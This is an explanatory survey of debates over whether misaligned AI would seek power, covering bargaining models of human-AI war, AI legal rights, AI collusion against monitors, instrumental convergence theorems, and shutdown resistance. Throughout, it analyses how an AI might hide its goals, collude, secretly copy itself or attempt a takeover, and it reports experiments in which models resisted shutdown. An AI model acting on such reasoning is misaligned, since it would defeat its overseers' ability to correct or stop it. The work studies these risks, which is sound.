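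Hanson thinks a coalition of AIs could in principle seize everyone else's property, as some human revolutionaries have done. He points out that most working adults could likewise kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks they refrain less out of altruism than because they fear punishment, disapproval, and that if they start one such seizure, they might become targets of the next. *The case for AI property rights* applies the same reasoning to AIs: if taking property by force became normal, even those who had lost nothing would feel less secure.

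The retirees have some protection that humans might lack. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many have retired parents, while no AI expects to become human. An AI's fear of being next also depends on whether the AIs could agree to stop once they had taken human property. European powers fought one another repeatedly but still divided most of Africa among themselves. Their treaties with one another did little for the people living there. AIs might find it easier to agree on a stopping point than those powers did. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments to one another that humans cannot.

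Hanson does not claim that people would stay in charge. He expects AIs' share of wealth to grow if they are more patient or productive than people, or better protected from theft. An AI doing work that its owners can't easily follow could also keep some of the benefit for itself, as human managers often do. He is much less alarmed by the prospect of people losing their position gradually, under rules that everyone follows, than by the prospect of them losing it violently.

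### The bargaining model of war

Barnett's claim that war is wasteful has a long history in political science. The philosopher Simon Goldstein examines it in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* using the bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, two parties dispute some resources and can either fight over them or agree on a split. Fighting destroys some of the resources, so the puzzle is why anyone fights at all.

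Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 1 in total. The winner of a war would take everything, and the AI would win with probability 0.6. Whoever wins, the AI would lose 0.1 from the fighting and humans would lose 0.2. The AI can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and humans can expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.8 to war.

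In general, if *p* is the AI's chance of winning, *a* its cost of war and *h* the human cost, both sides prefer peace whenever the AI's share *x* satisfies

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*

The width of this range is *a* + *h*, the combined cost of the war, which is 0.3 in the example. As Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains, there is therefore always a deal that both sides prefer to war, whatever the odds and however small the costs. The calculation doesn't involve shared values. Barnett therefore thinks it applies to misaligned AI, since economists already model people, firms and countries as caring only about themselves and don't conclude that such parties will usually fight.

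Goldstein measures the cost differently, as a fraction *d* of the resources that war destroys whoever wins. If the sides are evenly matched and war destroys 20%, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the AI's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is what the other side expects from war. The AI's share can rise to 1 minus that amount.)

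Peace in this model can be very bad for the weaker side. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.95 and the damage from fighting stayed the same, it would accept no less than 0.85 of what is in dispute. Humans would expect 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 from fighting, so they would do better to hand over everything than to fight. No war would follow, but humans could still lose everything in dispute. The model gives a reason to expect settlements instead of violence, but it doesn't guarantee that people keep a decent share.

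Goldstein also limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. As the gap in strength grows, the stronger side's losses from fighting shrink towards zero, and he compares the extreme case to people stepping on anthills. Barnett thinks the models hold up even when one side is much stronger. The arithmetic still works, but as the AI's losses approach zero and its chance of winning approaches 100%, the smallest share it would accept also approaches 100%.

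### When the two sides disagree about the odds

A deal can become impossible if each side is too confident. If the costs are the same as before, but the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9 while humans put it at 0.4, the AI will accept no less than 0.8 and humans will offer no more than 0.6. No split satisfies both, because the gap between their estimates (0.5) is larger than the combined cost of war (0.3).

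Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win one. The fighting might be over computer networks instead of territory, and biological weapons, for example, might not harm an AI at all. There would also be no earlier human–AI wars to learn from. An optimist can answer that both sides would find the odds equally hard to judge, which needn't make them disagree. Goldstein replies that humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, that many people will refuse to believe AIs can be anything but obedient tools, and that either side might bluff.

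A misaligned AI would have another problem in negotiating. Countries can display their missiles to get a better deal, but an AI that revealed its strength and real goals would give its developers reason to retrain it or switch it off. The bargaining model assumes both parties know they are in a dispute. An AI that is hiding its goals can't ask for concessions without revealing them, so people may never learn that a deal was possible.

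Barnett argues that irrationality doesn't make war the normal outcome, because people are already irrational and most of them, at any given time, don't live in a war zone. He also doubts that the sides in a war involving AIs would divide neatly into humans and machines.

### When power shifts

Peace can also fail when both sides know the odds exactly. Goldstein describes this problem in words, using two rounds of bargaining, and an extension of the earlier example shows how it works. The example now has two equal periods, each with resources worth 1. A war in the first period decides who gets the resources in both, and it reduces the AI's payoff by 0.1 and humans' by 0.2 in each period. The AI has a 0.1 chance of winning a war in the first period, but its chance will be 0.95 if the two sides wait until the second.

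If humans fight at once, they win with probability 0.9 and keep the resources of both periods:

0.9 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.4

If humans wait, they can get at most everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period the AI could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting, so it would accept nothing less, leaving humans at most 0.15. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.15. Humans do better by attacking now, even if the AI offers to give up everything in the first period.

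The war is still wasteful. The AI's expected payoff from it is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0, so if promises were binding, both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 1.6 over the two periods and the AI 0.4. But that deal would have to give humans at least 0.6 in the second period, when the AI could get a better settlement by threatening to fight. The AI can promise today not to make that threat, but humans have no reason to believe it.

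Political scientists call this kind of attack a preventive war. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and some scholars' view that Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. The rising side may see the attack coming and strike first. Goldstein expects the problem to be severe with AI because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own improvement.

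The size of the jump matters a great deal. In the example, humans would wait if the AI's later chance of winning were below 0.7, because they could then get more than 0.4 in the second period. Goldstein therefore suggests capping increases in AI capabilities. He also cites Fearon's argument that rational parties can often avoid war when power shifts smoothly, since they can keep adjusting the deal. This supports Barnett, who expects gradual change, but smooth shifts wouldn't help people keep their share, because each new deal would reflect the AI's greater strength.

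Some disputes are hard to settle because the settlement would change the balance of power. For example, an AI might want the right to improve itself, and humans might want a reliable off-switch. Conceding either would leave the side that conceded weaker in the next negotiation, and even a partial concession would weaken it somewhat.

Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AIs would be unusually hard to limit. Armies have often respected obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to protect. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein proposes creating such boundaries, for instance by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

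### Legal rights as a way to make promises credible

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib offer a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They assume that human-level AI systems will be misaligned by default, and argue that existing law makes conflict between these systems and humans more likely. An AI today can't own property or enforce a contract, so no court will hold its owner to a promise to leave it running or pay it for its work.

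They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. The numbers here are illustrative, with the human payoff first:

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack AI** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

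Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. These rights are meant to protect humans, so the argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious. They argue that a bare right not to be harmed would do little, whereas economic rights would let the two sides make many small deals over a long period. Each deal would risk little and give both sides more to lose from a war. If trade added 2 to each side's payoff from peace, the top-left box would become 5, 5, and attacking a peaceful partner would no longer leave the attacker better off. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack as well, so each would need some confidence in the other's intentions.

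Barnett (2024) says in a short post, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that the proposal matches many of his own views. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds a reason to act while AI systems are still fairly weak. A misaligned system that can't take over, and whose owners could modify it at any moment, is in a desperate position, so it may try to escape. Legal autonomy would give it a safer way to pursue its goals. Hanson likewise warns against enslaving AIs that might resent it, partly because he thinks freeing them would cost little. He expects AI workers to be so easy to create that their wages would stay close to the cost of running them.

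The proposal does more to make humans keep their promises than to make AIs keep theirs. A court can make a company pay an AI, at least while people obey courts. But in the power-shift example, war begins because humans can't trust a future AI that could defeat them, and such an AI could presumably ignore a court order too. Other powerful parties who wanted the law to survive would have to hold it to its word, which returns to Hanson's question of whether AIs would see an attack on human property as a threat to their own. Property rights could also speed up the shift in power, because a misaligned AI could earn money legally and spend it on more computers.

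Salib discussed practical difficulties in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), including whether companies could profit from building AIs with rights and how to tell where one AI ends and another begins. *The case for AI property rights* suggests that companies would have to persuade their AIs to repay the cost of training and running them, which would reward companies that solved alignment. It is harder to say where one AI ends. If a million copies of a model are running, a contract with one may not bind the rest, and a fine may not matter to any of them.

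### Checkpoints for intervention

Another argument relies on the number of chances people would have to stop a dangerous system. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of it from books and the press. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would want to preserve them until the economy was fully automated. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of malicious use.)

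Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints, which include:

- people's decision to build superintelligent AI at all
- people giving up control of the resources it needs
- the development of a fully automated economy
- people giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- people's chance to shut it down once it poses a threat

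At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene. They can therefore prevent an existential catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues don't think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is built would stop it. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people and break into military networks without anyone granting it access. It could copy itself to many places before people tried to switch it off, or become so involved in running power grids and banks that shutting it down would do serious damage. They find an earlier checkpoint, the decision not to build it, more promising, but this requires developers to recognise a dangerous system in advance and to cooperate in holding back. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can mislead. When the Future of Life Institute called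 for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is right to stress human choice but doesn't give a compelling reason to put less effort into reducing existential risk.

Swoboda and colleagues' verdict on the later checkpoints depends on how capable they assume the system to be. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI won't far surpass people with AI tools would expect those checkpoints to work much better. Swoboda and colleagues also assume the system already exists when governments decide who controls weapons and companies decide how much of the economy to automate. That is the most difficult time to make these decisions, and governments and companies could make them years before anyone built a superintelligence.

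Five checkpoints are also less reassuring if they tend to fail together. If each had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would fail about 3% of the time. But a single cause could make several fail at once. An AI that had fooled its developers about its goals would give them no reason to stop building it, restrict its access or shut it down.

### Karnofsky's reply: rivals can cooperate against people

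Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discusses the hope for a balance of power in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He agrees that it is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI. But he argues that rivalry among AI systems won't help if they have goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together against us. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there are, and what resources they have, compared with people.

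His argument doesn't require superintelligence. He assumes that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job takes about 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ per second to run. The computers that trained it could then run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

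Karnofsky expects a population of misaligned AIs to behave well most of the time while it waits for a good opportunity, as people who oppose a government often do before a revolution. To survive an attempted shutdown, it would need computers that people couldn't easily reach. It might persuade or pay human allies to rent them, or deceive a company about what its own servers were doing. AI systems that people relied on for defence could also help it from the inside.

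Karnofsky's argument explicitly assumes that, for some reason, people keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He leaves the defence of that assumption to other posts, and says only that AIs would have many ways to coordinate, such as emailing one another. *Some thoughts on “AI could defeat all of us combined”* objects that the argument requires smooth coordination across an enormous population. The objection is right that the argument depends on coordination. Karnofsky shows that a balance of power among AIs wouldn't protect people if all the AIs acted together, but he doesn't show that they would.

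In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists "AI checks and balances" among his reasons for hope. He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't judge the candidates alone but might get them to criticise one another, and would then only need to check some basic facts. Karnofsky isn't certain that catastrophe would be avoided, and he has little sympathy with anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

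### When would AI systems collude?

Collusion here means AI systems acting together against the people or systems meant to check them. Whether it happens depends partly on what each system would gain. For example, an AI that guards a company's servers might discover another system's plan to take over. On a scale where 1 is the best outcome by the guard's own goals, reporting the plan would earn a reward worth 0.3, if people deliver it. If the guard joins instead, the plan has an even chance of succeeding, and failure is worth 0.

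If the guard has different goals from the plotter, it might get only 0.4 from a successful takeover. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the guard does better by reporting. But if it thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their promise, reporting is worth just 0.15 and it joins. If the guard is a copy of the plotter and fully shares its goal, success is worth 1 to it. Joining is then worth 0.5, which is more than reporting would be worth even if people were certain to give the reward.

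Shared goals are the main reason to expect copies of one model to collude more readily than different models. This reason applies when the copies want the same outcome, such as producing as many keys as possible, and don't care which of them brings it about. Copies could instead have indexical goals, which refer to the agent itself. If each copy wants to keep *itself* running, or to earn rewards for *itself*, two copies can compete just as identical twins can. Barnett thinks AIs may well have goals of this kind. He also expects developers to adapt the same underlying model differently for different jobs, making the resulting systems less alike.

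*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* lists several conditions that affect whether AIs are likely to collude, including the scale on which they operate, how much their architectures differ, whether their goals are unrelated and how they make decisions. An agent that follows causal decision theory looks only at what its own choice would cause, so it takes the choices of any copies of itself as given. Another kind of agent might reason that identical copies in the same situation will choose as it does, and so cooperate with them without communicating.

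Barnett thinks this kind of reasoning gets too much attention, because the hard part of coordination is communicating and combining efforts efficiently. That is true of a coup, which needs timing and a division of labour, but less true of a cover-up, where a copy checking another copy's work only has to stay silent. A developer would therefore take a greater risk by using a model to monitor itself than by using a different company's model, even if neither model could organise a revolt.

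Goldstein recommends building AIs with a wide range of architectures for a similar reason. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of one man with six bullets, who can hold off a crowd of twenty if its members can't coordinate. But models from different companies may be less varied than they appear, since developers train them with similar methods and on much of the same text. Researchers can test how often AI agents in a group cover for one another, although today's agents may be a poor guide to more capable ones.

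Different systems could still share an interest in opposing people. An AI that wants to make keys and one that wants to win at chess disagree about how to use the world's resources, but neither wants its developers to change its goals. But they would have to divide whatever they took, which gives people a chance to split them. Suppose two AIs and humanity each hold a third of the power, so that any two can defeat the third. If one AI offers half of everything to the other for joining it against humanity, people can offer that second AI 60% to side with them instead. The first AI could then raise its offer, and whichever alliance formed, the party left out could offer one of its members a better deal.

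People can keep bidding only while the AIs value an alliance with them and believe their promises. If human strength fell from a third to a tenth, either AI could defeat humanity without help, and people would be too weak to tip the balance against a much stronger rival. Playing AI systems off against one another is therefore most likely to work early, while people still control the computers and the AIs have not yet learned how far they can trust each other.

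## Arguments that misaligned goals would not require disempowering people

An AI with little to gain from ruling the world might leave people alone even if no rival could restrain it. Sceptics who take this view make four separate claims about what a misaligned system might want:

- *Short-term.* The system cares about results that arrive soon, such as winning the game it is playing.
- *Satiable.* The system can meet its goal fully, or almost fully, with modest resources. Keeping one server running is an example.
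- *Narrow.* The system pursues its goal only within one kind of work and by familiar methods.
- *Nearly human.* The system wants something only slightly different from what people want.

A goal can fit one of these descriptions and not the others. An AI that wants as many keys as possible by midnight has a short-term goal that it can never satisfy, while one that wants a single statue to stand for ten thousand years has a satiable goal with a very long horizon. A system with nearly human values might still take power, but people would have less to fear from what it did next, so the claim about nearly human values also bears on Carlsmith's last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

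### Short horizons and narrow habits

Grace illustrates short-term goals with a timed chess game. A player who cares most about winning it shouldn't use up the clock gathering money to invest in better chess. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a similar example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would only delay the milk.

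Grace also doubts that companies have much reason to train AI with very distant goals, since people often plan years ahead but rarely a century. Grace acknowledges that training for short-term goals might still produce long-term ones by accident. Short-term goals also protect less against shortcuts than against slow plots. A chess player with ten minutes left may be able to break into the computer that keeps the score, even though ten minutes is too short to build a fortune.

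A perfect maximiser always takes whatever action best serves its goal, so it has a reason to control anything that affects that goal. Grace points out that no physical system can work out the best action every time, and describes a range of systems that pursue a goal less relentlessly. The range runs from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

Many useful systems might fall well short of that extreme. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would not tend to look for strange new ways to tidy the house. A more sophisticated AI might run Walmart by "behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", which would include business strategy but not manipulating everybody's brain.

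Grace expects some commercial pressure in this direction, because employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But companies would mainly consider their own interests, so they might choose more single-minded systems than would be good for everyone else. Some valuable jobs are also hard to do with narrow habits. A company that wants an AI to discover a new drug or find a flaw in a network needs the kind of search that the tidying robot lacks.

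*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly to the idea that an intelligent agent would have one overriding goal. Evolved agents such as humans don't have a single goal that ranks everything, and the paper argues that truly intelligent AI would have to be similarly flexible. History makes this only partly reassuring, because having families, friends and hobbies did not stop conquerors from conquering.

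### How close is close enough?

Human values vary from person to person. Grace argues that if an AI's values fell within that range, a future it controlled should be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other person. Showing that developers can't align AI perfectly is therefore not enough to show that catastrophe would follow. The gap between the AI's values and ours must also be large enough to cause one, and nobody knows how large that is.

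Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the case for AI catastrophe, has argued that even a small omission from an AI's values could be disastrous. An AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, yet AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. People can forget a whole feature when they write a list from memory, whereas a system that learns from many examples tends to get everything slightly wrong.

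The comparison is better evidence that AI can learn what people value than that it will adopt those values. Developers can compare a generated face with real ones, but they can't compare a model's goals with a correct set. They reward behaviour, and a scheming model would behave well too. Grace makes an exception for such models, because their real goals could be almost anything.

### When a takeover would be worth attempting

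A system's decision also depends on what it could get by cooperating. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and cooperation with people at *a*. If a takeover would succeed with probability *p*, the expected value of attempting it is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

The AI therefore attempts a takeover only if *p* is greater than *a*.

One hypothetical system has a satiable goal and already gets nearly everything it wants, so *a* is 0.99. A second is fairly content, with *a* at 0.8. A third expects its developers to retrain it and replace its goal, so cooperation is worth only 0.3.

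| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Satiable goal (*a* = 0.99) | Fairly content (*a* = 0.8) | Expects retraining (*a* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 50% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Attempts takeover |
| 90% | Cooperates | Attempts takeover | Attempts takeover |
| 99.9% | Attempts takeover | Attempts takeover | Attempts takeover |

The satiable system turns down a 90% chance of ruling the world, because it could gain only 0.01 and would risk losing 0.99. In the bottom row, where success is almost certain, even this system attempts a takeover. For example, an AI that only wants one server to keep running could make that slightly more certain by ensuring that nobody could ever unplug the server. A satiable goal therefore protects people well while takeover is risky, but poorly once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage.

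People partly determine how much a misaligned AI gains by cooperating with them. It gains less if they plan to retrain it and more if they credibly promise to let it pursue some of its goals, which is one attraction of Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights.

So far the example assumes that the AI doesn't care what a takeover does to people. It might, though. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. If an AI disliked the harm it would do, a successful takeover would be worth less than 1 to it. Call that value *v*. The AI would then attempt a takeover only if

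*p* × *v* > *a*

With *v* at 0.7 and *a* at 0.8, it would cooperate even if it were certain to win.

Thorstad concludes that the argument for catastrophe needs a severe kind of misalignment. The AI must either care far too little about human disempowerment or want something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it. He grants that training will produce unintended goals, but sees no example of misalignment close to this severe. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but a model that intended to deceive people would have given the same answer.

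### Agents with random goals

The classic argument for instrumental convergence goes further than the decision example, because it is meant to predict what an AI would do even if nobody knew anything about its goals. Several philosophers have tested the argument using decision theory, and their results differ partly because they make different assumptions.

Gallow considers a superintelligent agent called Sia. He grants that Sia has desires, acts rationally on them, and got them by something like a random draw from all possible desires. With a random draw, we have no reason to expect Sia to like one possible future more than another, and learning how much it likes one tells us nothing about how much it likes the others. Sia may care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself.

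On these assumptions, in any single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it alone. With *n* actions to choose from, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three actions.

Gallow does find that Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. As an example of the last bias, suppose Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others tomorrow. If each of the five is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, there is only a one in five chance that Sia takes today's prize.

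An AI that favours having more choices may risk its own survival to get them. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again after each round it survives. Only playing leads to further choices, so a Sia with randomly chosen desires is more likely to play than to stop. A future without humans might also contain fewer choices, because other agents create new decisions to make. Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources, improving technology or staying alive, and concludes that the biases he does find "at best weakly support" the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

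In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. His agent also has random goals and maximises expected value, but it cares only about final outcomes, not how it reaches them. He defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give those outcomes. For example, an agent that can choose any chance of rain between 20% and 80% has more power over the weather than one limited to 40% to 60%.

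Tarsney proves results for four versions of this definition:

- If one position offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If the extra options extend the range in every direction, as in the rain example, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position. It will even accept a small risk to get there.
- The other two versions compare the size of the ranges even when they involve different outcomes. If the larger range merely contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it. If it extends beyond that copy in every direction, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.

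Real choices are rarely that simple, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent would probably prefer. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

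Which position counts as more powerful depends on what the agent wants. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets 1 if it can rule out the bad outcome and 5/6 in the other position. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/3 if it can rule one out and 1/2 in the other position.

The problem largely disappears when an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Tarsney expects this to tempt most agents unless their alternatives are already very good or seeking it has serious downsides. But he thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to absolute power. This fits the table above, in which the three systems behave differently when the odds of success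 are middling and alike when success is almost certain.

Seeking power also doesn't have to mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has lost power to the others. Conflict arises when the parties want different things and won't defer to each other.

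Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gallow's agent, Sia, might dislike the act of gathering resources, and this can cancel out the benefit of having them. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents might still tend to seek power overall. We can't infer much about a particular AI from either result, because developers don't pick goals at random. A system rewarded in training for gathering resources would be more worrying than Sia, while one trained to avoid power would be less worrying than Tarsney's agent.

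### Counting reward functions

Computer scientists have also tried to prove that AI would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticised two of these attempts, and his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence concentrates on the better known one, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward. They show that under most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, states with more options are at least as good as those with fewer. A switched-off agent can only stay switched off, so most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

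Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Developers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can, for example, count sheep but can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most agents should choose to go there. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland is just another way of being switched off, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

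Another problem with the theorem is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road and strongly disvalues robbing her. Someone could swap those two values on paper, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. The counting argument for scheming has the same weakness. Thorstad's objections remove one argument for expecting AI to seek power, but they don't show that AI won't seek it.

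### Would an AI keep its goals?

An AI that expects to be retrained has a reason to resist only if it cares about keeping its present goal. Many advocates of instrumental convergence think almost any rational agent would care, because an agent that loses its goal will stop working towards it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to care about keeping its goal.

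Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing the button, loses the goal, and leaves the wall unfinished. She worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so the three philosophers conclude that she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time.

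In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic replies that Marian made her mistake when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew she had to press it to get one. Another critic distinguishes an agent that judges the future by the goals it has now from one that judges each moment by the goals it will have then. An AI of the first kind that wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime will refuse to become a cake-maker.

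Southan replies that the paper's argument is narrow. It doesn't predict that AI will abandon its goals, and it allows that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to keep them. It therefore works better as an objection to a claim about all rational agents than as reassurance about actual systems. Companies want AI that finishes what it starts, so they have a reason to build agents that would press Marian's button.

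### Resisting shutdown and causing a catastrophe

A satiable goal keeps people safe only while they let the AI satisfy it, because even a modest goal can give an AI a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose developers decide to switch off the satiable system before it has achieved its goal, so that cooperation is now worth 0.05 to it instead of 0.99. If its only alternative were a takeover with a 10% chance of success, it would attempt one.

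But takeover would rarely be the only alternative. If the AI had a 50% chance of secretly copying itself to another computer, and the copy would get 0.99, that plan would be worth about 0.5, five times as much as the takeover attempt. An AI can therefore have a strong reason to avoid being switched off without having any reason to disempower people.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that much of the research on shutdown overlooks the difference between resisting shutdown in ordinary cases and resisting it when the agent's actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Arguments for existential risk need it to be hard to build a capable agent that accepts shutdown in the second case. An agent that ignores a shutdown notice while doing homework might still stop if somebody explained that lives were at stake.

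The homework case is close to a real experiment. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

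Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear or conflicting instructions caused much of the behaviour, and notes that nothing in the task would have done significant harm. The results are weak evidence that models would cause a catastrophe to stay on, but better evidence that developers can't assume a model will stop when they first ask.

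The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its off button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog, for example, picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when asked. A request also carries information, because people who urgently ask an AI to stop have probably noticed something wrong.

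This reply assumes that the AI cares at least a little about what people want or what happens to them. An AI that didn't care would learn only that it had less time to act. Thorstad says that anyone who expects such extreme indifference needs to argue for it, since a dog that sometimes disobeys is still very unlikely to eat its owner. But a dog couldn't take control from its owner, so being wrong about its motives is less dangerous.

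Developers could also try to train AI systems to care little about their own survival. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference about how long a game lasts, while still collecting as many coins as they could in the time available. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In his example, pressing a button extends a game from two moves to five, which lets the agent collect both coins instead of one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while the neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Companies might be reluctant to accept this loss of usefulness unless they were worried about shutdown.

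### Training for longer tasks

The claim that AI will have short-term goals may become less plausible as companies train systems for longer projects. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) says that more capable systems stay coherent for longer because longer tasks require it. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Long tasks don't automatically produce lasting goals. An AI that spends a month writing software could have no goals left once the software is finished. During that month, though, it could still work out that more computing power would help and that a shutdown would ruin the project. A system that manages a company for years would have a time horizon like that of human managers, which is long enough for a great deal of planning.

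Amodei also discusses a more direct route from training to power-seeking. Developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. If gaining power helps with many of them, the model may learn to seek power in general, then treat the real world as just another task. Some people conclude from this that powerful AI will inevitably try to take over.

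Amodei rejects this conclusion, which he says rests on "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. In his experience, it is very hard to predict from first principles how a model will generalise from its training. He also thinks the argument wrongly assumes that a model must pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests that models learn many humanlike motivations and personalities, which he calls personas, from the text they are trained on. Later training mostly selects among these, and can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve.

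This puts Amodei close to the sceptics on the inference, but he still considers misalignment a real risk. He denies that it is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but thinks training will produce some strange behaviours that are focused, persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for what it has done to animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else.

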